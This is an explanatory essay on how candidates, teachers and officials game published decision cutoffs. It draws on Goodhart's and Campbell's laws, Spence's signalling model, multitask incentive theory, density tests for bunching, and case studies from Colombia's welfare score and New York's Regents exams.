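# How candidates game a published decision threshold

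## How a published cutoff comes to be gamed

A published decision threshold is a score that a school, employer, lender or public agency announces in advance, promising to accept every candidate who reaches it. University entrance marks and minimum credit scores for loans are examples. The decision-maker wants to accept only qualified candidates, but the candidates, who may be people or organisations, want to be accepted whether or not they are qualified.

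A decision-maker cares about a candidate's true quality, such as the ability to finish a course or repay a loan, but nobody can observe that directly on the day of the decision. The decision-maker therefore measures a visible feature that has gone along with quality in the past and sets a cutoff on it. Once the cutoff is public, a candidate who falls just short has a reason to raise the feature, which is often easier than becoming better qualified. Gaming means raising the feature without improving the underlying quality. Economists, lawyers and computer scientists have all studied gaming, and computer scientists call their branch of the subject strategic classification.

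### Counting books

The usual example comes from school admissions. In *Family scholarly culture and educational success*, Evans, Kelley and colleagues (2010) pooled surveys of more than 70,000 people in 27 nations, which asked adults roughly how many books were in their parents' home when the respondents were about 14. After adjusting for the parents' education, the father's occupation and the country's wealth, they estimated that a child would get 12.6 years of schooling in a home with 500 books and 9.4 years in a home with none. This 3.2-year difference is as large as that between children of university graduates and children of parents who left school after third grade.

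The number of books in a home predicts schooling because of what normally comes with it. In Australia, where the researchers also had data on reading habits, owning books and reading them correlated at 0.64, and only 2% of parents with 100 or more books never read. Evans and colleagues saw the low price of books as an advantage of the measure, since money is rarely the obstacle and the number of books therefore reflects a family's tastes more than its income. But nobody in these surveys stood to gain from a large number, so the 0.64 correlation describes books at their natural level, meaning the value a feature has when nothing depends on it.

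Suppose a school board reads this research and starts admitting children from homes with enough books. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) opens with this case. Parents who know that the number matters can fill an attic with books that nobody will read, because books are cheap. Their low price made the count attractive to sociologists, but it also makes the count useless to an admissions office.

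What parents pay to move the count away from its natural level is the manipulation cost. In the model of Hardt and colleagues, going from 50 books to 100 costs whatever the extra 50 books cost, and going down costs nothing. The family compares that cost with what a school place is worth to it. The change that leaves the family best off, given the rule and the cost, is its best response. Podimata (2025), in *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning; Robustness, Fairness, Improvement & Causality*, a survey of the field, writes the quantity that the candidate maximises as

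$$u(x, \hat{x}; f) = \mathrm{val}(\hat{x}; f) - \mathrm{cost}(x, \hat{x}),$$

where $x$ is the natural level, $\hat{x}$ the level that the candidate presents and $f$ the decision-maker's rule. With a cutoff, the value is all or nothing. That leaves a candidate below the line only two sensible choices: stay put, or move to the cheapest point that passes. Moving pays only if it costs less than acceptance is worth.

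The order of play also matters. The decision-maker announces the rule and commits to it, the candidates see it and adjust, and then the decision-maker applies it. Game theorists call this a Stackelberg game, in which the first player moves openly and cannot take the move back.

Cofone and Strandburg (2019) argue in *Strategic Games and Algorithmic Secrecy* that people can game decision rules only in a narrow range of situations, even when decision-makers disclose a good deal. They consider, among other things, how closely the measured features are tied to the factors that ought to decide the outcome, and how easily people can alter those features. A book count is only loosely tied to such factors and is easy to alter. A supervised mathematics exam is harder to game, since it is hard to raise the mark much without learning some mathematics.

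### Gaming, improvement and fraud

Many responses to a cutoff are welcome. In *The Algorithm Game*, Bambauer and Zarsky (2018) imagine an algorithm that estimates a person's health from food purchases and a fitness tracker. It is improvement when someone takes up exercise and eats better, because both the estimate and their health rise. It is gaming when someone buys carrots, leaves them uneaten and straps the tracker to the dog, because only the estimate rises. Bambauer and Zarsky don't mean "gaming" as a criticism, and they think everybody does it. For example, pupils take crash courses for entrance tests, and would-be home buyers start using credit cards to build a record of paying them off.

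The same act can be either gaming or improvement. In *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, Miller, Milli and Hardt (2019) consider a software company that scores job applicants partly on their open-source contributions, meaning code they have written for projects that anyone may use. If skill leads people to contribute but contributing teaches them nothing, an applicant who makes extra contributions raises their score without gaining skill. If people learn by contributing, the same extra work makes the applicant a better engineer. Miller and colleagues measure the improvement from a rule as the average true quality after candidates have responded, minus the average before. By their definition, the rule encourages improvement if the difference is above zero, and gaming otherwise.

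Extra books may be more useful than the attic story implies. In *Findings From A Randomized Controlled Trial, And The Impact We're Making*, Bernie's Book Bank reports a trial that randomly assigned sixty schools to either its book giveaway or a waiting list. Pupils in the giveaway schools got about seven free books a year and made statistically significant gains in reading. This is weak evidence about parents chasing a cutoff, because the charity was reporting on its own programme and the children had no school place at stake. Whether a purchase counts as gaming depends on whether anyone reads the books, which a count of books doesn't measure.

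Much of the theory assumes that changing a feature never changes whether the candidate is truly qualified. *Linear Strategic Classification with Endogenous Improvements* (2026) attributes this assumption to the classical model, then drops it. The assumption is roughly right when a candidate fills an attic with books and never reads them.

Fraud is separate from gaming, although writers draw the line in different places. Hardt and colleagues confine gaming to methods that are "not dishonest or against the rules". By that definition, a parent who buys 400 books and reports 400 has gamed the rule, while a parent who owns 20 and reports 400 has lied. Bambauer and Zarsky count some lies as gaming too. They distinguish altered conduct, where a person changes what they do and the measure records it correctly, from altered input, where the person reports something false, such as an understated income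 on a tax return. They admit that the line is blurry. The narrower definition is more helpful for a published cutoff because the remedies differ. An inspection would expose the parent who lied but not the one who bought the books.

### A cutoff at 60

A simple example shows how far gaming goes. There are 1,000 candidates, whose natural levels are spread evenly from 0 to 100, about ten to each point. Only those at 60 or above are qualified. Each point of increase takes the same effort for every candidate, and acceptance is worth the effort of a 10-point increase. Gaming does not change whether a candidate is qualified.

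The school publishes a cutoff of 60, and candidates respond to it. If they ignored it, the school would accept the 400 qualified candidates and nobody else.

| Natural level | Cost of reaching 60, in points | Gain from moving, after cost | Best response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | 0 | none, already passes | stay at 75 |
| 58 | 2 | 8 | move to 60 |
| 52 | 8 | 2 | move to 60 |
| 45 | 15 | −5 | stay at 45 |

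The candidate at 45 would have to spend 15 units of effort on something worth 10. Moving only to 55 would take 10 units and bring no reward, because 55 still fails. So this candidate doesn't move, and neither does anyone else below 50. (A candidate at exactly 50 would break even, and Hardt and colleagues assume that people in that position don't move.) Nobody moves past 60, because further points take effort and bring no further reward.

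Everyone between 50 and 60 therefore moves to 60. The school now accepts 500 candidates, half the population, and 100 of them, or a fifth, are unqualified. These are its only mistakes, since it turns away no qualified candidate. Qualified candidates don't have to make any effort to move. The 100 who moved put in an average of 5 points of effort each for a place worth 10, though this left them no better prepared.

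The scores now show about ten candidates per point up to 50, nobody between 50 and 60, a spike of 100 extra candidates at exactly 60, and ten per point again above that. This pattern, with an excess just on the passing side of a cutoff and a shortage just on the other, is called bunching. It is useful to researchers because they can look for it without knowing anyone's true quality. But it doesn't prove gaming, because the scores would look identical if the same 100 candidates had studied their way up to 60 and become qualified in the process.

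Refusing everyone who scores exactly 60 wouldn't solve the school's problem either. It would create a new cutoff just above 60, and the next year's candidates would raise their scores to meet it. The school could announce a cutoff of 70, but then qualified candidates in the sixties would also have to raise their scores.

### Four ways a measure fails

The arithmetic so far assumes, in the school's favor, that natural levels perfectly identify the qualified candidates. Real scores also contain luck, which misleads the school even when no candidate tries to raise their score.

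In a simple example, 900 candidates sit a test, 300 each with a true quality of 40, 50 and 60. Luck adds 10 points to a candidate's mark, subtracts 10 or does nothing, with equal chances. Across the whole group the luck cancels out, and the average mark equals the average quality, 50. With a cutoff of 60, 300 candidates pass on average: 100 of quality 50 who were lucky, 100 of quality 60 whose luck was neutral, and 100 of quality 60 who were lucky and scored 70. Their average mark is 63.3, but their average quality is only 56.7, because the cutoff selects for good luck as well as quality. A third of those who pass have a true quality below 60, while 100 candidates with a true quality of 60 fail because of bad luck.

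Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) call this the regressional Goodhart effect in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*. Goodhart's law is the adage that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. The paper separates four mechanisms behind the law, building on Garrabrant's earlier essay *Goodhart Taxonomy*, which illustrates each with basketball.

In the regressional case, the measure equals the goal plus noise. Height helps in basketball, but a random seven-footer is probably worse than the best player, who is shorter. This is the mildest of the four cases. A school that knows how luck affects its test can correct for it, so *Embedded Agency* (2019) recommends applying Bayes' rule. In the example, a mark of 70 means a quality of 60 on average, and a mark of 60 means 55, so a higher mark still indicates higher quality. But *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*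 (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) proves that the outcome depends on how common very large errors are. When the errors have a long tail, optimizing the measure ever harder can harm the goal.

An extremal effect occurs when selection reaches values so unusual that the old relationship no longer holds. The tallest person on record, at 8 feet 11 inches, needed leg braces to walk. Evans and colleagues used a survey question about books whose top answer was "1000 or more", so their results are a poor guide to a house with 30,000 books, which may well belong to a dealer.

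Causal effects come from the decision-maker's own intervention. Someone who notices that basketball players are tall and takes up basketball to grow has mistaken a correlation for a cause. A school board would risk the same mistake by sending families books in the hope of raising grades. Engzell (2021), in *What Do Books in the Home Proxy For?*, found that part of the link between books and achievement runs from achievement to books, because low achievers accumulate fewer books and also tend to underestimate how many there are.

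The adversarial kind requires a second party with its own aims. *Goodhart Taxonomy* describes people who learn which metric others use to choose between them, and then game it. Its basketball example, in which players lie about their height, is fraud in the sense used above. Manheim and Garrabrant also describe "cobra effects", in which the decision-maker's own incentive creates the problem. The name comes from a story, possibly untrue, that the British authorities in colonial India paid for dead cobras and people began breeding them. The book-counting school is similar, since parents had no reason to fill their attics until the board offered places in return.

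Gaming a published cutoff is a small part of the category of adversarial effects. A later critique, *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”*, argues that "adversarial" is too broad to be of much use, and that the regressional effect hardly seems to be what the original law was about. Both complaints have some merit. Luck on a test distorts selection whether the cutoff is public or secret, whereas candidates crowd at 60 only because they know where the line is. A cutoff is also much easier to analyze than adversaries in general, because the candidates' aim is plain, the rule is public, and one can at least try to estimate how hard it is for candidates to move. In the example, that was enough to work out who would move and how far.

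## Early laws and economic models, 1969 to 1991

Long before anyone modelled candidates and cutoffs, social scientists noticed that a number changes once something depends on it. The American psychologist Donald Campbell came to the problem through government statistics. In *Reforms as Experiments* (1969), he wanted governments to test social programmes as experiments, keep those that worked and drop the rest. This required honestly kept records, and Campbell warned that officials would change their record-keeping for political reasons once the public began to judge them by it.

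For example, recorded thefts of under $50 in Chicago shot up when Orlando Wilson reorganised the city's police. Wilson had predicted this, because he also reformed the record-keeping, and many complaints had previously gone unrecorded. Campbell thought Wilson had to change the record-keeping, because resentful patrolmen could otherwise have created an apparent crime wave by deliberately starting to record those complaints. Recorded homicides hardly changed. Campbell remarked that "not all measures are equally susceptible" but did not explain the difference. A likely reason is that a patrolman can leave a stolen bicycle out of the records without consequences for himself, whereas a body is hard to leave out.

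Campbell also recommended using cutoffs to test whether a program works, but gaming would ruin the test. If a fellowship goes to everyone above a certain score, the people just above and just below the line are nearly alike, so a sudden jump at the line in how well they do later is evidence that the fellowship helped. This comparison, called the regression discontinuity design, works only if people can't choose which side of the line they land on. When scores bunch just above the line, the people there include some who made an effort to reach it, and they may differ from the people who stayed below.

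By 1976 Campbell had turned the warning into two pessimistic laws. The more a society relies on a number to make decisions, the stronger the pressure to corrupt the number, and the more its use will distort what it was supposed to monitor. Campbell took the evidence seriously but admitted that most of it was anecdotal. The clearest case was an experiment in Texarkana, where private contractors taught children who had fallen behind and earned more when the children's test scores rose. The contractors taught the answers to questions on the final test. They argued that they had agreed to raise scores on that test and had done so.

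Campbell thought a test score may be a good guide to what a child knows under ordinary teaching aimed at general competence. When teachers make the score their goal, it becomes a worse guide and the teaching suffers. He added in passing that entrance examinations have similar problems.

Gaming a number can harm the underlying work more than it distorts the number. Campbell cited Jerome Skolnick's research on police departments whose superiors judged them by the share of crimes they solved. A burglar caught in the act could get a lighter sentence by confessing to more unsolved burglaries, and Skolnick believed that many burglars confessed to crimes they hadn't committed.

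### Goodhart's law and its later wording

Charles Goodhart, an economist at the Bank of England, reached a similar conclusion in 1975 from data in which nobody was trying to pass a test. In the early 1970s central banks hoped to limit inflation by controlling the amount of money in the economy. There are several ways to measure that amount, and each central bank tended to pick the one that had moved most steadily with national income. By 1975 many of these relationships between money and income had broken down, often most severely for the measure the central bank had picked. Goodhart told a conference in Sydney that a statistical pattern "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes".

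In 1971 the British authorities adopted a new approach to monetary management, which Goodhart (1984) called "troublesome and at times unhappy" in *Problems of Monetary Management*, a reprint of the Sydney paper. They lifted direct limits on bank lending and relied on interest rates instead, partly because Goodhart had estimated a stable link between interest rates, incomes and a broad measure of money that included interest-bearing deposits. The link failed within about two years. Goodhart mostly blamed the new competition between banks, which offered such high rates on large deposits that some borrowers could arguably profit by borrowing money and depositing it straight back in a bank. These deposits added to the measured stock of money, although nobody had spent anything.

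Goodhart's law, the most famous law about gamed measures, comes from a case that hardly involved gaming. The borrowers wanted a profit and had no interest in the money statistics, so they were not candidates trying to meet a threshold. The British government published no numerical monetary target until 1976. The statistical pattern broke down because the authorities had changed the rules under which banks did business. In Manheim and Garrabrant's classification, that is closer to a causal effect than an adversarial one.

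In the encyclopedia entry *Goodhart's law* (2018), Goodhart described the original remark as a "humorous, throwaway line" based on some limited observation and no deeper analysis. The entry also makes a point that applies to cutoffs: an authority that has set a target often wants to show that people have met it, and may ignore manipulation it notices.

The best-known wording of Goodhart's law, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure," comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, who published it in a 1997 article about audits of British universities. She took the idea from a 1996 essay on accountability by Keith Hoskin, who called it Goodhart's law and stated it just as absolutely. In Strathern's example, the more everyone expects good exam results, the less those results distinguish one student from another.

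Strathern's wording is easy to remember and applies to hospitals and sales teams as well as money, but it drops the idea of degree. Campbell wrote of more and less, and Goodhart of a tendency, while in Strathern's sentence a measure is either good or it isn't. At the school with a cutoff of 60, 80% of those accepted were still qualified after the gaming, compared with 40% of all candidates, so the score was far better than a lottery. Nobody could calculate the 80% from any of these sayings, because they leave out how hard it is for people to move a measure and what they gain by moving it.

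### The Lucas critique

The American economist Robert Lucas made a related but much more formal argument in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976). Economists in the 1960s and 1970s forecast the effects of a new policy by fitting equations to past behaviour, then changing only the policy in those equations. Lucas objected that the equations summarise choices people made under the old policy. People choose what is best for them in the circumstances they expect, so if the policy changes, their choices change and the equations no longer describe them.

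Lucas's most concrete example is a tax credit for firms that buy equipment. Earlier economists had estimated its effect by treating every change in the credit as permanent. But governments wanted to use the credit against recessions, which meant switching it on and off, and a firm that expects the credit to vanish next year has a good reason to buy this year. Let $r$ be the annual cost of capital and $\delta$ the share of its value that equipment loses each year. When a permanent credit comes in, the amount of equipment that firms want rises in proportion to $r + \delta$. When the credit comes often but never lasts, the rise is in proportion to $2 + r - \delta$. With $r = 0.14$ and $\delta = 0.15$, the ratio is

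$$\frac{2 + 0.14 - 0.15}{0.14 + 0.15} = \frac{1.99}{0.29} \approx 7.$$

In a milder case, where firms go without the credit for five years on average and then have it for one, the true effect is about 4.5 times the forecast. Lucas expected a more realistic treatment of delays to reduce these figures somewhat, but he still thought the forecast could be several times too low.

The same reasoning undermined the Phillips curve, the observed tendency for unemployment to be low when inflation was high. In Lucas's model, firms produce more when prices rise faster than expected, because each firm mistakes part of the general rise for stronger demand for its own product. This creates a steady statistical link between inflation and output as long as average inflation stays the same. A government that permanently raises inflation to exploit the link gains nothing, because firms come to expect the higher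 rate.

Unlike the one-line laws, this argument has stated limits. Lucas accepted that the existing models forecast well over short periods. He also thought that economists could predict the effect of a policy if it followed a rule that everyone understood, so policy makers who want to forecast how citizens will respond "must take the latter into their confidence". This gives a school a reason to publish its cutoff, because it can at least try to calculate how candidates who know the rule will respond, even if that response is unwelcome.

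Lucas's firms do weigh costs against benefits, but they have nothing to hide. The government wants them to invest, and no firm is trying to pass for a better one. A cutoff, by contrast, is meant to separate people whose differences the decision-maker can't see. Michael Spence, another American economist, had published a model of that problem three years earlier.

### Spence's signalling model

Spence's *Job Market Signaling* (1973) models an employer who can see how much education an applicant has but not how productive the applicant will be. Some workers produce 1 and others produce 2. An amount of education $y$ costs a less productive worker $y$ and a more productive worker $y/2$, counting effort as well as money, perhaps because more productive workers find studying easier. The model assumes that education teaches nothing useful at work. Employers compete for staff, so they pay each worker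 what they expect that worker to produce.

Suppose employers believe that anyone with education of at least $y^*$ produces 2 and that anyone with less produces 1. As with any cutoff, a worker will get either no education or exactly $y^*$. Getting it raises pay from 1 to 2, a gain of 1. The less productive worker would have to spend $y^*$ to get that gain, and so stays out if

$$2 - y^* < 1, \quad \text{that is, if } y^* > 1.$$

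The more productive worker spends only $y^*/2$, and so gets the education if

$$2 - \frac{y^*}{2} > 1, \quad \text{that is, if } y^* < 2.$$

Any education requirement between 1 and 2 therefore sorts the workers perfectly. The table compares each worker's pay after the cost of education with the pay of 1 they would get without it.

| Required education | Less productive worker would keep | More productive worker would keep | Who gets the education |
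|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.6 | everyone |
| 1.2 | 0.8 | 1.4 | only the more productive |
| 1.8 | 0.2 | 1.1 | only the more productive |
| 2.4 | −0.4 | 0.8 | nobody |

With an education requirement of 0.8, employers would pay everyone 2, find that some workers produce only 1, and have to change their minds. Requirements of 1.2 and 1.8 both give employers the result they expected, but each productive worker spends 0.6 on education under the first and 0.9 under the second. The extra 0.3 is wasted because the lower requirement already sorts workers perfectly. The lowest requirement that works is just above 1.

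Even that may leave every worker worse off. If half the workers are of each kind and employers ignore education, everyone earns the average, 1.5. With a requirement of 1.2, the less productive earn 1 and the more productive keep 1.4 after the cost of their education, so both lose. The more productive gain only when they are scarce enough. If they make up a quarter of the workforce, the average wage is 1.25, and they gain from a requirement of 1.2 but lose from one of 1.8. Education makes nobody more productive in the model, so it adds nothing to total output and its whole cost is waste. Outside the model, sorting may offset some of this cost by helping firms put people in jobs that suit them.

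Education can't sort workers if it costs both kinds the same. If both pay $y$, then both get the education when the requirement is below 1, and neither does when it is above 1. The range of useful requirements shrinks as the costs get closer. If the more productive worker pays $0.9y$ instead of $0.5y$, the range runs only from 1 to about 1.11. If education became ten times cheaper for everyone, employers could still sort workers perfectly by requiring an amount between 10 and 20. The signal fails when the difference in costs disappears, as may happen when software lets anyone write a polished application with almost no effort.

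The school commits itself to a rule, but Spence's employers start with a belief, set wages by it, and keep it if the workers they hire turn out as expected. Odd results can therefore last. Suppose again that half the workers are of each kind, and that employers pay 1.5 to anyone with education of at least 0.4 and 1 to anyone with less. Then all workers get 0.4, because it costs them at most 0.4 and raises their pay by 0.5. The educated recruits produce 1.5 on average, as employers expected. Everyone still has to get the education, even though it now reveals nothing about them. Because nobody applies without it, employers never find out that they are wrong about workers who lack it.

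Employers can also hold different beliefs about groups that are otherwise identical. Spence considered men and women with the same distribution of productivity and education costs. Employers might require an education level of 1.2 for men and 1.8 for women, and their hiring experience would confirm both beliefs. The more productive women would then earn 1.1 after education costs, while equally productive men would earn 1.4.

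### Where Spence and the laws disagree

Campbell and Goodhart started with an informative measure and predicted that it would get worse once people had a reason to change it. In Spence's model, by contrast, education is uninformative until employers reward it. If employers ignored it, nobody would get any, since it takes money and effort and teaches nothing, and all workers would look alike. The reward gives productive workers a reason to stand out by getting educated. All of this education is gaming by Miller and colleagues' definition, because it raises nobody's true quality. Yet employers make no mistakes, because the only workers who game the rule are those they wanted to hire anyway.

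The disagreement is about which candidates find it hard to change the measure. A measure still works as a target if unqualified candidates would have to spend more money or effort changing it than acceptance is worth, while qualified candidates would spend less. Books in an attic fail this condition, since a book costs the same whoever buys it. The test in Texarkana also failed it, because a contractor can teach a weak pupil a list of answers without making the pupil any better at the subject. The school's cutoff of 60 partly meets the condition, because it deters only those unqualified candidates who start far enough below the line.

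Neither side had much evidence about how common each case is. Campbell's examples were anecdotes, mostly of failure, and people are more likely to tell stories about measures that failed than about those that kept working. Spence's arithmetic proves that requiring effort can make a measure informative, but it can't establish that real degrees work this way, or that studying is hardest for the people who would be worst at the job. The difficulty might depend on family money instead, and then the requirement would pick out the rich.

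### Holmström and Milgrom on unmeasured work

In Spence's model, workers waste effort on education but neglect nothing else to get it. The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom dealt with neglect in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (1991), which considers an employee with several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure. One of their examples was a proposal to pay teachers by their pupils' test scores. Opponents feared that teachers would drill basic skills and stop encouraging curiosity, which standard tests don't measure.

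In the starkest version, a teacher is happy to work 40 hours a week, however the hours are divided. On a fixed salary, the teacher has no reason to refuse the school's preferred split, say 20 hours of drill and 20 of open discussion. When the school adds a small bonus for test scores, each hour moved from discussion to drill earns the teacher a little more, so the teacher spends all 40 hours on drill. If the school considers an education without any discussion worthless, even the smallest bonus is worse than none. A test that measures basic skills perfectly and a teacher who responds eagerly to money would normally be reasons to offer a bonus, but here they make it more harmful.

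Usually the trade-off is less extreme. Let $b_1$ be the value to the school of a unit of measured work and $b_2$ the value of a unit of unmeasured work. Let $g$ be the amount of unmeasured work that the teacher drops for each extra unit of measured work. With the simplest quadratic effort costs, Holmström and Milgrom's formula for the best bonus per unit becomes

$$\alpha = \frac{b_1 - g\,b_2}{1 + r\sigma^2(1 - g^2)},$$

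where $r$ is now the teacher's dislike of risk and $\sigma^2$ the amount of luck in the scores. The top line is what the school gains from an extra unit of measured work, minus the value of the work that the teacher drops to do it. The bottom line reduces the bonus when scores are noisy, because a cautious teacher dislikes having pay depend on luck.

Suppose luck plays no part, so the denominator is 1. If measured work is worth 4 a unit, unmeasured work is worth 6, and each extra unit of one displaces half a unit of the other, the best bonus is $4 - 3 = 1$. If the tasks didn't compete, it would be 4. If unmeasured work is worth 8, the best bonus is zero, and if it is worth more than 8, the school would do better to penalise high scores. When more of one task leads to more of the other, $g$ is negative and the school should pay more than the measured work is worth by itself.

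This partly explains when Campbell's laws apply. The distortion does great harm when the unmeasured work is valuable and people can easily drop it, and little harm when the measured task is most of what matters. The harm can arise without deception or scores that don't reflect real ability. The drilled pupils really can do the exercises on the test, but they have missed the discussions.

The advice is hard to apply to a cutoff, because acceptance is all or nothing and the school has no bonus per point to reduce. The school can try to make less depend on the result. In the example with the cutoff of 60, if a place were worth the effort of gaining 5 points instead of 10, only candidates between 55 and 60 would raise their scores to the cutoff, and the school would admit 50 unqualified candidates instead of 100. But the school doesn't control employers or the other schools a candidate could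 attend, and much of a place's value depends on them.

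## Gaming at real cutoffs in schools, hospitals and welfare programmes

Economists have often found bunching, like the spike at 60 in the school example, in the records of real public services, where a cutoff can decide who gets a diploma or subsidised health insurance. The person who moved the score was usually a teacher, doctor or official rather than the candidate.

### Testing for a jump at the cutoff

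*Manipulation of the Running Variable in the Regression Discontinuity Design* (McCrary, 2007) proposed a test that is now common practice. The paper introduces the test with a story about a doctor who randomly assigns heart patients to two waiting rooms, planning to give a drug to everyone in room A and a placebo to everyone in room B. If the patients find out, many will move to room A. The doctor can tell something is wrong because room A is crowded, even without knowing who switched.

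At a cutoff, the equivalent of a crowded room is bunching. The researcher counts people in narrow bands of the score, making sure that no band straddles the cutoff, and then fits a smooth curve to the counts on each side separately. If the right-hand curve reaches the cutoff at height $f^+$ and the left-hand curve at height $f^-$, the jump is

$$\theta = \ln f^+ - \ln f^-,$$

which is zero when the two curves meet. Suppose they reach the cutoff at 12 and 8 candidates per point. The jump is then $\ln(12/8) \approx 0.41$. With 1,000 candidates in all and a smoothing window of 10 points, McCrary's formula gives a standard error of about 0.32, so a jump of this size could easily be chance. With 100,000 candidates in the same proportions, the standard error is about 0.03, and chance is no longer a plausible explanation. This is why the test works best on the records of large exams and national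 programmes.

A smooth distribution doesn't prove that nobody gamed the rule. Pupils who cram for an exam may gain 3 points or 12, so their marks spread over a range instead of piling up at the pass mark. The density test also fails when people move scores in both directions. McCrary imagines an exam that decides who must go to summer school, marked by teachers who know which pupils it would help. The teachers fail some pupils who had just passed and pass an equal number who had just failed, so the totals on each side of the line stay the same and the test detects nothing. Ishihara and Sawada (2020), in *Manipulation-Robust Regression Discontinuity Designs*, set out the assumptions about people's behaviour needed for the test to reliably detect manipulation that matters.

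A jump at the cutoff also doesn't prove that anyone changed a score. McCrary tested for jumps in two kinds of vote involving the US House of Representatives. He found none at the winning line in popular elections to the House from 1900 to 1990, as expected when nobody controls thousands of secret ballots. He found a large one in votes by House members, where many more bills narrowly passed than narrowly failed. Members can trade votes, which could explain the jump, but so could the fact that bills are more likely to reach the floor when their backers expect to win. A similar jump would appear at a school if people who already knew they had scored 58 didn't apply.

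The records' main gap is each person's natural level, which McCrary's model includes but nobody observes. Suppose that only half of the 100 candidates between 50 and 60 had moved up to 60. The school would then find about 60 people with that score, of whom 50 had moved up and ten would have scored 60 anyway. A researcher could say that the odds are five to one that any one of them moved up, but not which ones did, or whether a particular person who moved started at 51 or 59. To find that out, someone has to observe the same people when nothing depends on the score, as researchers later did with phone users in Kenya.

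### Colombia's poverty score

In the 1990s Colombia began using a poverty score, from 0 (poorest) to 100, to direct its welfare spending. Municipal staff interviewed families at home about their housing, utilities, schooling and income, and a computer program turned the answers into a score. Urban families scoring 47 or below could get subsidised health insurance. Camacho and Conover (2010), in *Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility*, examined records collected between 1994 and 2003 on about 18 million people in urban areas.

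Some time after July 1997, the central government explained the formula to municipal officials in a presentation and a pamphlet. Before that, there was no clear drop in the number of people scoring just above 47. A sharp drop appeared in 1998 and grew over the following years. Camacho and Conover then applied the formula to ordinary household surveys from 1993, 1997 and 2003, in which families had no reason to look poor. Those scores showed no sudden drop at 47 in any of the three years, so neither the formula itself nor the 1999 recession can easily explain the drop that began in 1998.

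People seem to have changed the answers more often than the scores. When Camacho and Conover recalculated the scores from the recorded answers, most of them matched, but some of the answers were hard to believe. One municipality recorded interviews with about 45,000 people from different neighbourhoods on a single day, all with a score of 31 and the same schooling, earnings and possessions. Nationwide, about 415,000 people had suspiciously similar answers. Of these, 97% scored below 47, compared with about half of people in the 1993 survey.

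By the narrow definition used earlier, inventing answers is fraud rather than gaming, and it produces a different pattern of scores. Candidates in the school example stop at 60 because every further point takes effort, but an official inventing a family's answers can produce a 31 as easily as a 47. A density test at 47 would miss all of those 45,000 people, so the jump at the cutoff probably understates the number of false scores.

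Local politicians stood to gain votes. The jump was larger where the previous mayoral election had been close, but only in records from the six months before an election. A one-standard-deviation increase in electoral competition was associated with an increase of about 0.18 standard deviations in the jump. Mayors couldn't serve consecutive terms, but they could still help their party or a chosen successor. The main deterrent was the risk of exposure, and the jump was slightly smaller in places with more newspaper readers and community organisations. This comparison is weak because such places differ in many other ways.

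Families may have cheated as well. Camacho and Conover mention stories of people who hid their possessions or borrowed children for the interview. The timing suggests that officials were responsible, but not conclusively, because around the same time the public was learning that they needed a low score and not just an interview.

By a rough calculation, three million people had their scores changed, equal to a third of the number who should have qualified according to the surveys. The cost was about 7% of the health and social security budget. None of these people had become poorer, so the score got worse at identifying the poor. It also became useless for the kind of comparison Campbell had recommended, between people just above and just below the line. Camacho and Conover acknowledge that the manipulation could have done some good if the extra beneficiaries needed help. When the government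 replaced the system in 2003, it kept the new formula secret.

### Teachers and the New York pass mark

To finish high school, pupils in New York State need to pass Regents exams in five core subjects, each marked from 0 to 100. For years the pass marks were 55 for the most basic diploma and 65 for the standard one. Teachers at the pupil's own school marked the exams. In *The Causes and Consequences of Test Score Manipulation*, Dee, Dobbie and colleagues studied 1.6 million of these exams, taken by about 515,000 New York City pupils between 2004 and 2010.

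The researchers needed more than a test for a jump to estimate how many marks had been raised. They fitted a smooth curve to the number of exams at each mark, leaving out the marks around 55 and 65, and used it to estimate how many exams would have landed there without manipulation. The number of exams missing below each cutoff should equal the number of extra exams at it. The two were similar, so the researchers averaged them. In the school example both numbers are 100, which is 10% of all candidates and 100% of those within reach of the cutoff. In New York, teachers had raised the marks on 5.7% of all core exams and 43.9% of those that would otherwise have fallen just short. In history, a pupil was 14 times as likely to get 65 as 64, according to Andrews (2016), who reported on the research for Stanford University.

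The pupils could hardly have done this themselves. Each exam had its own chart for converting raw marks into the final score, and only the markers had the chart, so a pupil couldn't aim for exactly 65.

The shape of the gap also suggests that teachers manipulated scores less when it was harder to do. In English, one extra mark on an essay usually added four points to the final score, so a paper on 61 to 64 needed one generous mark to reach 65, while a paper on 60 needed two. Teachers seem to have been less willing to help the pupil on 60. Changing a multiple-choice answer is also harder to justify than marking an essay generously. A 2001 chemistry exam with only multiple-choice questions still had jumps at 55 and 65, but they were much smaller than those in similar exams.

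Dee and colleagues found little sign that teachers raised marks because schools were under pressure to produce good results. Teachers raised 60% of near misses before the federal and city accountability systems began, and 42% afterwards. Schools that had missed their federal targets raised about as many as schools that had met them. In an experiment that paid staff at some schools for better results, those schools raised slightly fewer than the others. Dee and colleagues conclude, mostly by elimination, that teachers wanted to spare their pupils the consequences of failing. Pupils with good behaviour records were more likely to benefit, while Black and Hispanic pupils were less likely to benefit than others with the same marks.

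In February 2011 the *Wall Street Journal* published an analysis of the scores. The state then stopped schools from re-marking papers that had narrowly failed, and the city began moving marking to central sites, starting with pilot schools. The table gives the share of near misses that teachers raised to 65 in the June exams.

| Year | Marking rules | Pilot schools | Other schools |
|---|---|---|---|
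| 2010 | own school marks, re-marking allowed | 73% | 62% |
| 2011 | own school marks, no re-marking | 17% | 13% |
| 2012 | central marking in pilot schools only | 0.4% | 12% |
| 2013 | central marking everywhere | about 0 | about 0 |

The cutoff stayed at 65, everyone still knew it, and a diploma was worth as much as before. The manipulation ended because people who wanted to help a particular pupil no longer could. It is less clear whether central marking alone would have been enough, since no school tried it while re-marking was still allowed.

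The reform also let researchers study how the extra points affected pupils. Nobody can tell which papers teachers had raised, so Dee and colleagues compared pupils near the line before and after the reform, using pupils with higher marks to allow for other changes over time. A raised score made a pupil 16.7 percentage points more likely to graduate but 9.8 points less likely to take the courses for the most advanced diploma. The second estimate is much less certain, with a standard error of 5.1.

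The likely reason for the second effect is that pupils who fail have to study the subject again. A raised score cut the chance of retaking the exam within two years by about 70 percentage points, and the chance of reaching 75 in that time by 14 points. Gaming here left some pupils knowing less than if they had failed, whereas in the school example it left true quality unchanged. It extended other pupils' education by keeping them from dropping out, and a raised score added about 0.4 years of high school on average.

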